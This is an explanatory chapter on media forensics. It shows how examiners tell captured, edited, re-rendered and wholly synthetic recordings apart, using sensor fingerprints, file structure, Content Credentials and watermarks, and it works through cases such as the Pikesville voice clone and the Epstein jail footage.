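# Telling Edited Recordings from Wholly Synthetic Ones in Forensic Analysis

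## Captured, edited and wholly synthetic recordings

Media authentication is the branch of forensic science that tries to determine how a disputed photograph, sound recording or video was made. The practice is nearly as old as photography. In 1851 Marcus A. Root examined a supposed colour daguerreotype under a microscope and found that it had been coloured by hand. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which publishes guidance for forensic laboratories, counts this as the first documented image authentication.

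Root's plate was a real photograph with paint on it. Generative models, which are programs that learn from large collections of examples and then produce new images, sound or video, can make a picture with no underlying photograph. This section therefore distinguishes three kinds of file. A *captured recording* is an image, sound or video that a sensor or microphone made by registering something in front of it. An *edited recording* is a captured recording whose content someone later changed, leaving part of the original. A *wholly synthetic recording* is a file that software made without using a captured recording of the depicted event.

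In everyday speech, people call both edited and synthetic recordings "fake", and much of the research uses the same label. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real or Fake*, object that this one label covers a restyled portrait of a real person, a news photograph with an object inserted, and a scene that no camera recorded. Gallina, Fiorucci and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Localization*, likewise replace the usual choice between real and generated with three classes: real, fully generated and tampered.

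### From the lens to the saved file

The difference matters to an examiner because a camera leaves traces in the pictures it records. Light passes through optical filters and a lens, which focuses it on the sensor. No lens focuses every wavelength perfectly, so the red, green and blue parts of the picture are slightly out of line with one another. The sensor is a grid of light-sensitive elements, one per pixel, each behind a filter that admits only red, green or blue. The camera therefore measures one colour at each pixel and estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. Because the filters repeat in a regular pattern, the estimates leave a faint periodic relationship between neighbouring pixels across the whole frame.

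The elements also differ slightly in sensitivity because manufacturing is never perfectly even. The resulting fixed pattern, called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), is faintly present in every image from the sensor and works as a *sensor fingerprint*. IEEE's overview *Image Forensics* notes that this fingerprint can link a picture to one particular camera even after someone has stripped the descriptive data from the file.

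Software inside the camera then corrects the colours, enhances the picture and compresses it. JPEG, the usual format, discards fine detail in each block of eight by eight pixels, which leaves a faint grid along the block edges. Phones often also merge several exposures into one picture. IPTC's *Digital Source Type*, a vocabulary the news industry uses to label images, lists this as "multi-frame computational capture", separate from ordinary digital capture, but counts both as samples from real life. Finally, the camera writes the file, usually with metadata such as the model, time, settings and a thumbnail.

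Verdoliva (2020) explains in *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* that manufacturers build and tune these stages differently, so the regularities vary from one camera model to another. A *capture trace* is any such regularity left by a physical recording device.

Sound goes through a similar chain. A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and the circuits behind it may add a small constant voltage (a DC offset), which shifts the whole waveform off its midline. Nearby mains electricity sometimes adds a hum. The recorder measures the voltage thousands of times a second, rounds each measurement to one of a fixed number of levels, usually compresses the result, and stores it with a header describing the device and settings. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Audio Authentication*, version 1.3 of 2018, defines the original recording as "the first manifestation of sound in a recoverable stored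 format". A re-encoded copy is not an original under this definition, though it can still hold useful evidence.

### What an editor does and what a model does

Editing a photograph changes part of it and leaves the rest. Verdoliva lists the common operations: pasting in material from another image (splicing), cloning something already in the frame (copy-move), and covering an object with invented background (inpainting). The editor may then resize, rotate or recolour the new part to match its surroundings. The unchanged part keeps the traces left by the camera, and these expose the edit. If someone pastes a figure into a JPEG and saves the file again, the background shows traces of two compressions and the figure does not. The figure's block grid may also be misaligned with the background's, and its demosaicing pattern may come from another camera.

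Some edits affect a whole recording. A widely shared video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, made her seem drunk or confused because somebody had slowed it down, although every frame came from a camera.

Software trains a generative model by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model's output shares the statistical patterns of its training examples. The model then computes every pixel or sound sample from a text description, a sketch or some other prompt. No light passed through a lens to make the picture, and no sensor elements, each with its own sensitivity, measured it. The file instead contains *generator traces*, regularities that come from the way the model builds its output. For instance, many image models enlarge a small internal grid to full size, which tends to leave texture smoother and more regular than a camera would.

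*EviDet* (2026) compares how a *detector*, a classifier trained to score files as real or machine-made, responds to real, tampered and wholly synthetic images. The detector computes a map of how strongly it responds to each area of an image. The average response was 0.0555 for real photographs, 0.0325 for tampered ones and 0.0279 for wholly synthetic ones, so the tampered images were closer to the synthetic ones on this measure. They resembled real photographs only in how concentrated the response was in a few places (0.0753 for tampered images, 0.0750 for real ones and 0.1131 for synthetic ones), though the response did rise around the altered part. These are averages over whole classes, so they describe a tendency and cannot settle the origin of a single disputed picture.

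### Why the two claims need different evidence

An edited recording is made from an earlier one, so an examiner can look for a break inside the file, where a changed part meets a surviving part. The examiner can also look for the earlier version, which may be on the phone that took it, in a backup, or elsewhere on the web. Verdoliva shows an altered image of the activist Emma Gonzalez tearing up the US Constitution, and a search could find the original and remove the doubt.

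A break in a recording can come from pausing the device rather than from later editing, as a worked case in SWGDE's audio guide shows. One party says that a recorded conversation is continuous; the other says that someone paused the device. The laboratory makes test recordings on a recorder of the same model, one of them with a deliberate pause. It also uses an editing program to cut a piece out of a copy of the disputed file. In the edited copy's header, the program's name replaces the recorder's. The disputed file still has the recorder's details, along with time stamps for a 36-second session in which the device was paused for 32 seconds. Its waveform breaks at about 2.7 seconds in the same way as the test recording with the pause. The examiner concludes that the file is consistent with an original recording and contains a pause.

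None of this helps much with the claim that nothing was ever recorded. Because that claim concerns the whole file, there is no surviving part to compare with a changed part, and no original to find. The examiner has to rely on finding both that the expected capture traces are missing and that generator traces are present.

Neither missing camera traces nor the presence of generator traces is strong evidence on its own that an image is wholly synthetic. Synthetic images may well lack a camera's noise and optical flaws, but a genuine photograph can also lose them after heavy compression or resizing. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Image Authentication*, version 2.0 of 2025, states that a lack of evidence for a particular camera does not rule out that the camera took the picture. *TGIF2* (2026), a study of images altered with generative tools, reports that authentic photographs have set off detectors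 after a generative model regenerated all their pixels without changing what they showed.

People confuse the two inquiries partly because the same physical trace can serve both. *Digital Image Forensics vs. Image Composition* (2016) distinguishes two uses of the sensor fingerprint and the demosaicing pattern. Examiners can check these traces over the whole frame to help show whether the file is a native camera image, or area by area to help show where someone changed it. A strong fingerprint over most of a photograph is therefore good evidence that a camera was involved, but poor evidence that the rest is unaltered.

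Editing does not imply synthesis, or vice versa. A pasted figure does not show that a model made anything, since the figure may come from another photograph. Nor does it show that a camera took the background, because people can edit generated pictures too. An edit proves only that an earlier file existed, and whether that file was a captured recording needs its own evidence. The absence of a seam does not point to a camera either, since a wholly synthetic image may have none if the model made it all in one go.

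The opposite mistake, concluding that nobody altered a recording because a detector found no sign of generation, is probably easier to make. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) notes that the high accuracies developers publish typically come from tests on fully synthetic images, and that the same detectors do worse on photographs with an inpainted region. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) is somewhat more encouraging, because detectors trained on a wide range of generators could often tell that a picture contained an inpainted region. They did worse when that region covered less than 20% of the image, and a face in a crowd or a number on a door covers much less than that.

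Li and colleagues distinguish camera evidence from scene evidence. They hold that restyling a photograph with a generative tool damages only the camera evidence, while full synthesis damages both. Local tampering is harder to classify. They write in their overview that it corrupts camera traces across the whole image, but in their introduction that untouched regions may keep them. Both can be true, depending on whether the tool leaves the surrounding pixels alone or recomputes the entire picture. The researchers present the categories as reference cases, not as a complete list of what can happen to a file. They add that a synthetic scene can be perfectly coherent, which limits how much scene evidence can prove.

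### A cloned voice and a staged scene

Some files, such as those made with a cloned voice, seem to fall between the categories. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Finley (2024), in *Disgruntled high school athletic director uses AI to clone principal's voice*, that online services need about 30 seconds of someone's speech. The software learns what the person sounds like and then speaks whatever the user types. Because real recordings of the person went into the process, it may be unclear whether the result is an edited recording or a wholly synthetic one.

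A disputed clip that a model generated from samples of a person's voice is wholly synthetic under the definitions above. The samples come from other occasions, and no microphone recorded the person saying the words in the clip. An examiner who found the samples would have the model's raw material, not an earlier version of the clip. If the forger had instead cut up real recordings and joined the words into a new sentence, the result would be an edited recording, and the originals would be worth looking for.

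The case behind Finley's article shows how hard it can be to separate editing from synthesis. In January 2024 a clip circulated in which the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks. One analyst found traces of AI-generated content with human editing afterwards. Farid, giving a second opinion, found that someone had spliced several recordings together, which is equally consistent with genuine speech and with cloned clips. He told the Associated Press that he had not confirmed that the recording was fully AI-generated. Siwei Lyu, who also studies deepfakes, told The Baltimore Banner that the clip had both the slightly flat tone of a generated voice and signs that someone had put different pieces together.

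The Baltimore County Police Department's *Athletic Director Charged in Pikesville High School AI Case* (2024) cites both analysts and further investigation for the conclusion that AI generated the recording. Farid's finding supported the weaker claim that the clip was not authentic, but it did little to show that AI had generated it. That conclusion had to rest on the other analyst and the detectives' wider inquiries. Newsday reported that the school's former athletic director later entered an Alford plea, acknowledging the evidence without admitting guilt, to a charge of disrupting school operations and received four months in jail.

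A staged scene is the reverse problem, because nothing is wrong with the file. In July 1863 the photographer Alexander Gardner and his assistant Timothy O'Sullivan photographed a dead Confederate soldier on the battlefield at Gettysburg. According to the National Archives' *The true story behind the Gettysburg sharpshooter*, they then carried the body more than 40 yards to what they took to be a sharpshooter's position and photographed it again. Historians accepted Gardner's captions for over a century. More recently, the Queens District Attorney in New York has charged several people over car crashes allegedly staged for insurance money, one of which a driver's dashcam recorded. If the charges are right, the dashcam accurately recorded a staged crash.

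An unedited recording of a staged scene will pass tests for edits or generation, as it should. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Video Authentication* notes that a video file may come straight from the camera and still show scripted, re-enacted events. Exposing the staging takes information from outside the file, such as measurements at the scene or other pictures of it. Gardner's earlier photograph of the same body in a different place is evidence of this kind.

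### What the professional guides mean by their terms

Examiners' reports take their terms from professional guides, which define the categories slightly differently than this account does. Besides SWGDE's image guide, the main one here is the *Standard Guide for Image Authentication* (2021), a draft that the US Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC) released for comment.

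| Term | SWGDE, 2025 | OSAC draft, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Alteration | Changing image features "through artistic means" | Changing image features through editing techniques |
| Manipulation | Altering an image's appearance so that misrepresentation or a mistaken reading results | Altering structure, appearance or features with the intention to mislead |
| Compositing | Duplicating and combining elements of one or more images, including cloning and cut-and-paste | Duplicating or combining elements of one or more images |
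| Computer-generated imagery | Creating still or animated content with imaging software or AI generators | Creating digital content by non-photographic means |
| Staging | Physically altering a scene before image acquisition | Altering a scene before image acquisition |

SWGDE defines manipulation by its effect, while OSAC defines it by its purpose. Purpose is hard for an examiner to judge because pixels contain no record of the editor's intent. However, OSAC's list of possible opinions does not refer to purpose. An examiner may report manipulation when the changes appear to misrepresent something, and alteration without manipulation when they do not. Brightening a dark photograph would normally count as alteration without manipulation.

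Neither guide separates editing from full synthesis as clearly as the evidence requires. SWGDE lists image generation among common manipulation techniques, and its sample propositions are only "authentic" and "not authentic". OSAC's opinion of manipulation describes imagery altered from its original structure or content, which hardly applies to a wholly synthetic picture that never had an original. Such a picture fits better under what OSAC calls source authentication, which checks whether a file's claimed origin is true. The guides also differ on staging. SWGDE lists it among the things an examiner may look for in the content, perhaps with help from scene investigators, whereas OSAC puts detecting it outside the scope of authentication.

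Both guides distinguish integrity from authenticity in almost the same words. *Integrity* means that a file has not changed since a stated moment, such as its seizure by police. *Authenticity* means that the recording is what someone claims it to be. Laboratories check integrity with a hash function, which computes a short string of characters from a file's contents. Any change to the file will, for practical purposes, always produce a different string. Matching strings show that a copy is identical to the file it came from, but both guides caution that a match cannot show whether the depicted scene is true.

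A wholly synthetic image has perfect integrity if police copy it correctly from a suspect's phone. A truthful photograph that a messaging service has recompressed will not match the original's hash, but it still shows the scene that was in front of the lens. In SWGDE's case of the paused recorder, the laboratory hashed the compact disc on arrival, before examining the audio. The hash linked every later copy to that disc, but the laboratory needed the test recordings to explain the break at 2.7 seconds.

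## Framing the question and reading the file's history

The request that starts work on a disputed recording can combine the questions of editing and synthesis. In the first worked example in SWGDE's image guide, police have downloaded pictures in a suspected child exploitation case. They ask whether the child is real "and/or" whether anyone manipulated the images. Most of the images show no lossy compression, but the analyst finds the eight-by-eight blocks of JPEG compression in one large part of one picture. The light, scale and depth of field in that part also do not match the rest, and the analyst reports that one image appears manipulated.

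That answers the question about manipulation but leaves open whether a camera ever photographed a real child.

### Four accounts in place of two

Examiners turn a request into *propositions*, competing accounts of a file's origin that can be tested against one another. SWGDE's sample pair, "authentic" and "not authentic", is too coarse for this because "not authentic" covers both a photograph with a pasted figure and a picture that no camera took. If a camera's sensor fingerprint is present everywhere except around one figure, that is good evidence that somebody pasted the figure in, and equally good evidence against the claim that software made the whole picture. An examiner could correctly report "not authentic" in this case, but a reader who had heard rumours of AI could take the report as confirming them.

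Four propositions distinguish these histories. They use the term *re-rendered recording* for a captured recording that someone has passed in full through a generative model, so that every pixel or sample is new even where the scene is unchanged.

| Proposition | What should exist outside the file | What the picture or sound should show |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered capture | The device, perhaps the original file, often other recordings from the same session | Capture traces throughout, as far as later compression has left them |
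| Captured, then edited | An earlier version without the change | Capture traces in the surviving part, and a break where it meets the change |
| Captured, then re-rendered | An earlier version of the same scene | Weak or missing capture traces, with generator traces throughout |
| Never captured | No earlier recording of the event, but possibly a prompt or a generation log | Missing capture traces, with generator traces throughout |

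Re-rendered and wholly synthetic files may give almost the same results in tests of their pixels or samples. The main difference is that a re-rendered file was made from an earlier recording, which the examiner usually has to look for outside the file.

The propositions concern content, so a photograph that a messaging service has shrunk is still an unaltered capture, although its traces are weaker. Similarly, retouching a generated picture doesn't make it a capture. An unaltered capture can have a false caption, so the examiner has to test the claimed time and place separately.

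SWGDE suggests asking whether another party had access to the imagery and the skill, time, hardware and software to manipulate it. These questions can help rule out elaborate manual editing, but they are much less useful for ruling out synthesis, which may take only one typed sentence.

### What to ask for

In both of SWGDE's worked examples, the analyst calls the investigating agency before testing anything, to check that the laboratory has received all the material. According to the guide, the examination may be limited or impossible if the examiner needs more images and cannot get them.

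Each upload, download or re-save can destroy part of a file's history, so the examiner should ask for the earliest surviving copy and find out how it was made. Examining that copy is the best test of whether a recording is an unaltered capture. If its content differs from that of the disputed copy, comparing the two reveals the edit directly.

Examining the phone, camera or recorder that may have made a file can help show whether the file was captured or wholly synthesized. In SWGDE's second example, police have seized two phones and want to know whether either one took some pictures found on the internet. The files contain no camera make, model or serial number. After learning that the agency has already documented both phones thoroughly, the analyst gets permission to take new photographs with them, which changes the data they hold. A comparison of sensor fingerprints then supports the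 opinion that one of the phones took the pictures. This is strong evidence against full synthesis, though parts of the pictures could still have been edited.

**Neighbouring shots.** SWGDE recommends authenticating a series of images, or a video, because a skilled person can alter a single picture in ways that a trained examiner may miss. Shots from the same session should match the disputed one in weather, clothing and camera settings. A shot that doesn't match the others is probably an edit. The absence of other shots is at most slight evidence of synthesis, since people often take only one photograph or delete the rest. Generators can also produce several related pictures, so a series found on the device is stronger evidence than a series supplied by a party to the dispute.

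**The alleged source image.** Anyone who says a picture was edited or re-rendered is claiming that an original exists, so the examiner should ask for it. If the two files match everywhere except in one area, the disputed picture is probably an edit. If they show the same scene but differ in fine detail throughout, re-rendering is likely, although heavy recompression also changes fine detail. Failing to find an original does not show that none existed.

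When two files are similar, the examiner also needs to know which came first. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), describes an attack in which someone gives a real photograph to a generator and gets back a similar synthetic picture. A detector correctly identifies that picture as synthetic, and the attacker uses the result to cast doubt on the photograph. Dated copies or the camera itself can show that the photograph is older.

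**The account or app.** A generation service may keep its users' prompts and uploads. An uploaded photograph of the same scene suggests the file was re-rendered or edited, and a text prompt alone suggests it was fully synthesized. Young and colleagues recommend that companies give forensic investigators access to provenance signals too weak to show the public, such as approximate matches to files the company has on record. If a search finds nothing, the file may still have come from a service the examiner didn't ask. Many people also run models on their own computers, where there may be no log.

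Some of what investigators know should not reach the examiner. SWGDE allows the examiner to receive information about the suspected tampering but wants irrelevant information kept to a minimum, and suggests that a case manager reword the request if necessary.

### Reading the file itself

A file holds more than its picture or sound. SWGDE calls the rest its structure, and has examiners study it on a working copy.

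**Metadata.** Cameras usually store their metadata in a block called EXIF. Editing programs often add a second block called XMP, which may list the program and its saves. Anyone can change either block, so a camera's name in the metadata is weak evidence that the camera took the picture. Clean metadata is also weak evidence that a picture is unaltered. In SWGDE's first example, the files had camera settings, thumbnails, matching creation and modification dates, and no tags from image-processing software. The analyst still concluded from the picture itself that one image appeared manipulated.

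Metadata is more useful when it conflicts with someone's account, for instance when it lists a phone model that was not yet on sale on the claimed date.

Some editing programs change the main picture without updating the camera's thumbnail, a small preview that then still shows the earlier version. A mismatch between the two is strong evidence of an edit, because software that generates a picture in one go has no earlier version to leave behind. However, the mismatch does not show that a camera took the earlier version.

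**Container structure.** The container is the arrangement of labelled parts that holds the compressed picture or sound and the file's other data. Devices and programs differ in which parts they write and in what order, so the examiner compares the disputed file with test files from the same device model running the same software. A difference usually means that another program has written the file since capture, which is a reason to doubt that it came straight from the device. However, that program may only have copied or converted the file.

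A video's metadata may be stored inside the file, in a separate "sidecar" file, or in an outside database, according to IPTC's guide for video. An examiner who receives only the video should therefore ask whether the organisation that supplied it also keeps a sidecar file or database record.

JPEG turns each 8×8-pixel block into 64 numbers, which measure patterns from flat tone to fine detail. The program saving the image divides each number by an entry in a compression table and rounds the result. If the number is 47 and the entry is 10, the program stores 5, and a viewer later multiplies 5 by 10 to get 50. The viewer needs the table to do this, so the table stays in the file.

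Manufacturers and software companies choose different tables. If the claimed phone never writes the table found in the file, some other software saved it last. That counts against the proposition that the file came straight from the phone, but it does little to distinguish the other three propositions, because the same program can save an edited photograph, a re-rendered one or a generated picture. It also doesn't prove that the content changed, because phones that store photographs in a newer format often convert them to JPEG when the owner shares them, and the conversion writes a new table.

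**Software tags.** A tag from an editing program shows that the program wrote the file at some point, but the user may have pasted in a person or only cropped the frame. Tags that mention AI need the same caution because, as Young and colleagues point out, some photo apps apply AI touch-ups without the user realising.

Uploading or sending a file can destroy this evidence. Some social media sites remove metadata on upload, and messaging apps often do the same while recompressing the picture. The camera's thumbnail, container and compression table tend to disappear as well, and the service writes its own. A photograph and a generated picture that have both been through the same platform can then look alike in every respect described so far. The new structure may still help test a claim about where the file came from, for instance if someone says it came directly from a camera but it has the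 structure of a platform's download.

### Signed records and watermarks

*Provenance* means the history of a file, from its creation through each later change. Content Credentials are signed records meant to make that history harder to fake. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies formed in 2021.

The camera or program makes a list of statements about the file, adds a hash of the content, and signs the package with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature and recompute the hash, and the check fails if the statements or the content have changed since the signing. The specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, limits the check to whether the statements belong to the file, have the correct form and are free of tampering.

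C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains how these records distinguish editing from synthesis. The first action in each record's history has to be either "created", for a new file, or "opened", for one that began as an existing file, which the record then lists as its parent. Later actions can each have a source type from IPTC's vocabulary, such as digital capture, or "trained algorithmic media" for content made by a model. The examiner has to read the action, the parent and the source type together.

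| First action | Other entries | What the signer is claiming |
|---|---|---|
| Created | Digital capture | A device recorded the scene |
| Created | Trained algorithmic media | A model made the whole file |
| Opened, with a camera original as parent | Crop or similar edit | Someone edited a captured recording |
| Opened, with a camera original as parent | AI enhancement | Someone used a model to edit or re-render a captured recording |
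| Opened, with a generated image as parent | Human edits | Someone retouched a picture that nobody captured |

The source type alone can mislead. In C2PA's example of an AI-modified file, the enhancement step has the value "trained algorithmic media", as a picture made from a text prompt would. The value describes only that step. The word "opened" and the listed parent are the only signs that there was an earlier file. A website that displays only the source type could label a real photograph as wholly synthetic. The "human edits" value has the reverse problem, since it may describe edits to a generated image.

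IPTC describes "composite synthetic" as a mix of synthetic and camera-captured elements, whereas C2PA requires only that at least one element come from generative AI, so under C2PA's wording the label does not guarantee that any part came from a camera. IPTC has withdrawn an older value, "software image", for being too generic, but it may still appear in old files.

C2PA lists three source types for generative content, and none is specific to re-rendering. The closest covers any "augmentation, correction or enhancement" with a generative model, which could mean a repaired scratch or a completely new set of pixels. C2PA also lets software record which region a model changed and store the prompts and reference images used to generate a file. An examiner who has those entries can often tell a local edit from a re-rendering. If a placed element has no record of its own, the signer may declare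 what it was, and the examiner has only that declaration to rely on.

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive the loss of all the file's metadata. Software changes the pixels or sound samples too faintly for people to notice, but a matching detector can find the changes later. Google's SynthID marks the output of the company's generative models this way. Young and colleagues note that detection is probabilistic, with false alarms and misses, and that attackers can remove or forge marks.

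A watermark also does little to distinguish an edited recording from a wholly synthetic one, because AI tools can mark a real photograph after a small edit. It is evidence that someone used the watermarking company's software on the file.

### When records are present, missing or in conflict

Young and colleagues worked out how much these records can establish together. They assumed favourable conditions, in which an online service makes the file, signs a record, adds a watermark and stores a soft hash. A soft hash is a short code calculated from a simplified version of the content, so that similar copies get the same code. Young and colleagues call this fingerprinting, but it is unrelated to a camera's sensor fingerprint. The service also keeps databases that link the watermark and the soft hash to the signed record.

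The study listed 60 combinations of results that errors and attacks could produce, and only 20 gave high confidence. In 16 of these, the attached record was valid and its hash matched the file. In the other four, the attached record was missing or did not match, but the watermark led to a stored record that matched. The 60 are types of outcome, not a sample of real files, so this does not mean that a third of real files would give high confidence. According to the study, most files are likely to have nothing that anyone can verify until more companies adopt the standard.

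High confidence here means that the file is the one the signer signed and that the statements have not changed, but the statements may still be false. Microsoft can vouch for a picture that its own servers generated and signed, but an owner with full control of a camera or laptop may be able to make it sign something false. Young and colleagues conclude that ordinary offline devices cannot give high-confidence results without secure hardware. A valid record of AI generation from a well-run online service is therefore stronger evidence than a valid record of capture from an ordinary device.

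An examiner can infer very little from a missing record. *Content Credentials* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, stresses that the system is voluntary and that people may leave records out for privacy or technical reasons. It advises against trusting media less just because there is no record. A missing record matters more if the claimed camera signs every picture and the copy supposedly came straight from that camera.

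Conflicts between a file's attached record, watermark and metadata can help show what happened to it. If the attached record fails validation but the watermark leads to a stored record that matches the file exactly, someone has probably replaced the attached record. If the watermark leads to a record that does not match, the file has probably changed since the service signed it, or somebody has forged the watermark. A file whose metadata names a camera but which carries a generator's watermark is harder to interpret. It could be a photograph with an AI edit, a re-rendered photograph, or a synthetic picture with metadata copied from another file, and the examiner needs the source image or the account history to decide.

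Some conflicts are deliberate. In one of the study's scenarios, an attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph, and the tool adds an accurate record that AI modified part of the image. If a website reduces this record to an "AI" label, the photograph looks synthetic, although nobody has forged anything. The study proposes showing the original as a thumbnail and marking the edited area, so that viewers can judge how much the change matters. For the examiner, a record like this is evidence that the image began as a captured photograph, despite the label.

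The reverse attack replaces the records in a generated picture with a false one that describes a camera capture and is signed with a stolen certificate. Checking software can catch this if the certificate's owner has reported the theft and the list of trusted signers is up to date. Otherwise the false record may pass. An examiner who has only the record cannot rule this out, which is one more reason to ask for the camera.

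### The Epstein jail footage

In July 2025 the US government released almost 11 hours of video from the Manhattan jail where the financier Jeffrey Epstein died in August 2019, and described it as "full raw" footage. A Department of Justice memo used the video to support the finding of suicide, on the grounds that the camera would have recorded anyone entering Epstein's tier.

WIRED had forensic experts examine the file's metadata. According to Liddell's *Controversial video showing Jeffrey Epstein’s cell door before his death was ‘modified’* (2025), they found signs that someone had assembled the file from at least two clips, probably in Adobe Premiere Pro, and saved it at least four times in 23 minutes on 23 May 2025. The on-screen clock jumped from 11:58:58 p.m. to midnight. WIRED said that the metadata did not prove deceptive manipulation, and PetaPixel's *Metadata Reveals Epstein Security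 Video Was Edited, Wired Finds* (2025) noted that the metadata did not show whether anyone had changed the footage before each save. Hany Farid told WIRED that the file was not fit for court and that the government should export the video directly from the original system.

CBS News found further signs of processing. A mouse cursor and a menu were visible, and the shape of the frame changed slightly at midnight. Experts concluded from these signs that the file was a screen recording made of two parts. Attorney General Pam Bondi blamed the missing minute on a nightly reset of the jail's recorder, but a government source told CBS News that explanation was wrong.

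FBI documents described in CBS News' *Mystery of the missing minute from Epstein jail video solved* later explained what had happened. The FBI had destroyed its master copy after closing the case. In May 2025 an agent used screen-capture software to re-record another copy, stored as two files on the same type of recorder the jail used, and missed 62 seconds before midnight. A specialist converted the recordings to a format that Premiere could open, trimmed surplus time from the end of a clip, and adjusted the shape of the frame. WIRED had been right that someone had trimmed a clip by nearly three minutes.

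Of the four propositions, the evidence fits the one that the recording was captured and then edited. It had been cut and joined, so calling it "raw" was wrong, but a program's name and a list of saves don't show whether a camera filmed the corridor. The screen recording also shows that a file can lose its original container and metadata, and have every pixel replaced, without the use of a generative model.

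In September 2025 Congress released a fuller version that included the missing minute, and CBS News' *What the "missing minute" in the Jeffrey Epstein jail video shows* reported nothing unusual in that minute. The copy had no metadata to help confirm it was a direct export. It was also smaller and jerkier, at 352 by 240 pixels and 4 frames a second, compared with 1920 by 1080 and 29.97 for the FBI's version. Experts thought how it was exported from the recorder could explain this. A screen recording can have any frame size, so the FBI version's larger picture was not evidence that this version was closer to the original.

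Even a perfect export of the video would not have proved what the Justice Department wanted it to prove. CBS News compared the video with diagrams of the jail and found that the staircase to Epstein's tier was almost entirely out of the camera's view.

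## Testing whether a camera recorded the image

The sensor fingerprint is in the pixels, so an examiner can look for it even when a file's metadata and signed records are gone. This is the best single test for separating an edited photograph from a wholly synthetic picture, because a match is positive evidence that a particular sensor was involved. Most other evidence against synthesis is a failure to find signs of a generator.

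### How the comparison works

If a perfect sensor would record the value $I_0$ at some pixel, a real one records slightly more or less, by a fraction $K$ that belongs to that pixel and stays the same from one picture to the next. With random noise $\Theta$ added, the recorded image is

$$I = I_0 + I_0K + \Theta$$

Each symbol stands for a grid of numbers, one per pixel, and $K$ is the sensor fingerprint. Where $K$ is 0.01, the camera records 101 instead of 100 in a bright area and 10.1 instead of 10 in a dark one, so the fingerprint is faint in dark areas. It is absent from pure white areas because every sensor element there has reached its maximum.

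The fingerprint is too faint to see, so the examiner first removes the scene. A denoising filter $F$ makes a smoother copy of the image $I$, and subtracting that copy from the image leaves the *noise residual*, $W = I - F(I)$. The residual contains random noise, any fine detail the filter removed with the noise, and the fingerprint multiplied by the brightness.

To estimate $K$, the examiner needs reference pictures from the camera. Evenly lit shots of a blank surface work best because they leave little scene detail in the residuals. Recent studies have mostly used 20 to 35 pictures per camera. For each picture, $W_i$ is roughly $I_iK$ plus noise, and the value of $K$ that fits all of them best, by least squares, is

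$$\hat K = \frac{\sum_i W_i I_i}{\sum_i I_i^2}$$

In effect, this averages the residuals, giving bright pictures more weight. Random noise mostly cancels because it differs from shot to shot, while $K$ stays the same. Programs then usually subtract the mean of each row and column to remove patterns that many cameras share, which come from demosaicing and the sensor's circuits.

A questioned picture from the same camera should have a residual that resembles $I\hat K$. The program measures the correlation between these two grids, then slides one across the other and measures it again at every other alignment. The peak-to-correlation energy (PCE) is the square of the highest correlation divided by the average squared correlation at alignments away from the peak:

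$$\mathrm{PCE} = \frac{\rho_{\text{peak}}^2}{\text{mean of } \rho^2 \text{ elsewhere}}$$

The wrong alignments show how much correlation arises by chance in this picture. Researchers and laboratories usually accept a match if the score is above 60. At a score of 60, the peak is nearly eight times the typical size of the chance correlations.

### Reading the result

A high score, with the pattern present over the whole frame, is strong evidence that a camera captured the picture. A generative model learns the features that photographs share, which don't include the fingerprint of one phone. Adding camera-like grain will not produce a match either. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* describes a test in which added artificial noise with the statistics of real sensor noise failed to reproduce the camera's own pattern.

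A determined forger can fake a camera's fingerprint. Goljan, Fridrich and Chen, in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, consider an attacker who estimates the fingerprint from a set of the camera's pictures and adds it to an image from a different camera. They developed ways to detect this, but an examiner who finds a match should still ask who else had a set of pictures from the same camera.

A fingerprint that is missing from only one region points to an edited photograph. The program finds these gaps by computing the correlation block by block. However, the fingerprint is also weak where the scene is dark, white or heavily textured, and some phones create gaps through their own processing. In *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images*, Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río (2025) examined a Samsung portrait-mode picture in which the phone had blurred the background to imitate an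 expensive lens. The blurred area did not match the phone's fingerprint at all, while the same shot before blurring matched fairly evenly across the frame. iPhones also keep the unblurred shot, which can be recovered by switching the effect off, so an examiner with access to the phone can check whether the blur explains the gap.

Finding no match anywhere is weak evidence on its own. The picture may be wholly synthetic or re-rendered, it may come from a camera nobody has tested, or it may be a photograph that has lost its pattern. Resizing and cropping move the pixels out of line with the sensor's elements, although a program can search for the right scale and position. Heavy compression discards the fine detail that holds the pattern. Video stabilisation shifts each frame. Phones that merge several exposures move parts of each frame to line them up first. In one merged Samsung picture, the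 pattern had shifted by up to five pixels, in different directions in two corners. A comparison that assumes a single alignment can miss a true match in such a picture.

An inpainting tool that rebuilds the whole picture can remove the camera's fingerprint everywhere, even when the edit is small. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* found that this rebuilding destroyed the correlation with the sensor pattern, and that copying the original background pixels back restored it exactly. A real photograph can therefore look wholly synthetic on this test after someone uses such a tool to change the number on a door.

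### How often the test is wrong

The error rates that examiners usually cite come from one experiment. In *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification*, Goljan, Fridrich and Filler (2009) used over a million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, taken with 6,896 cameras of 150 models. At a threshold of 60, about one comparison in 100,000 matched a picture to the wrong camera, and the test found 97.6% of the true matches.

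This false positive rate is reassuring when the candidates are two seized phones, but if police searched a database of 10,000 fingerprints, about one search in ten would produce at least one false match. The rate is for ordinary Flickr photographs. *Forensic Camera Identification* (2024) notes that the version of the test accepted in court depends on this rate, and describes how to measure errors separately for badly exposed pictures.

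The larger problem is that cameras have changed. Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020), in *A leak in PRNU based source identification*, repeated the test with 45 smartphone models and 25 models of larger camera, most of them recent. They gathered about 33,000 Flickr pictures, built a fingerprint for each user's device, and made about 81,000 comparisons between these fingerprints and pictures from other devices of the same model.

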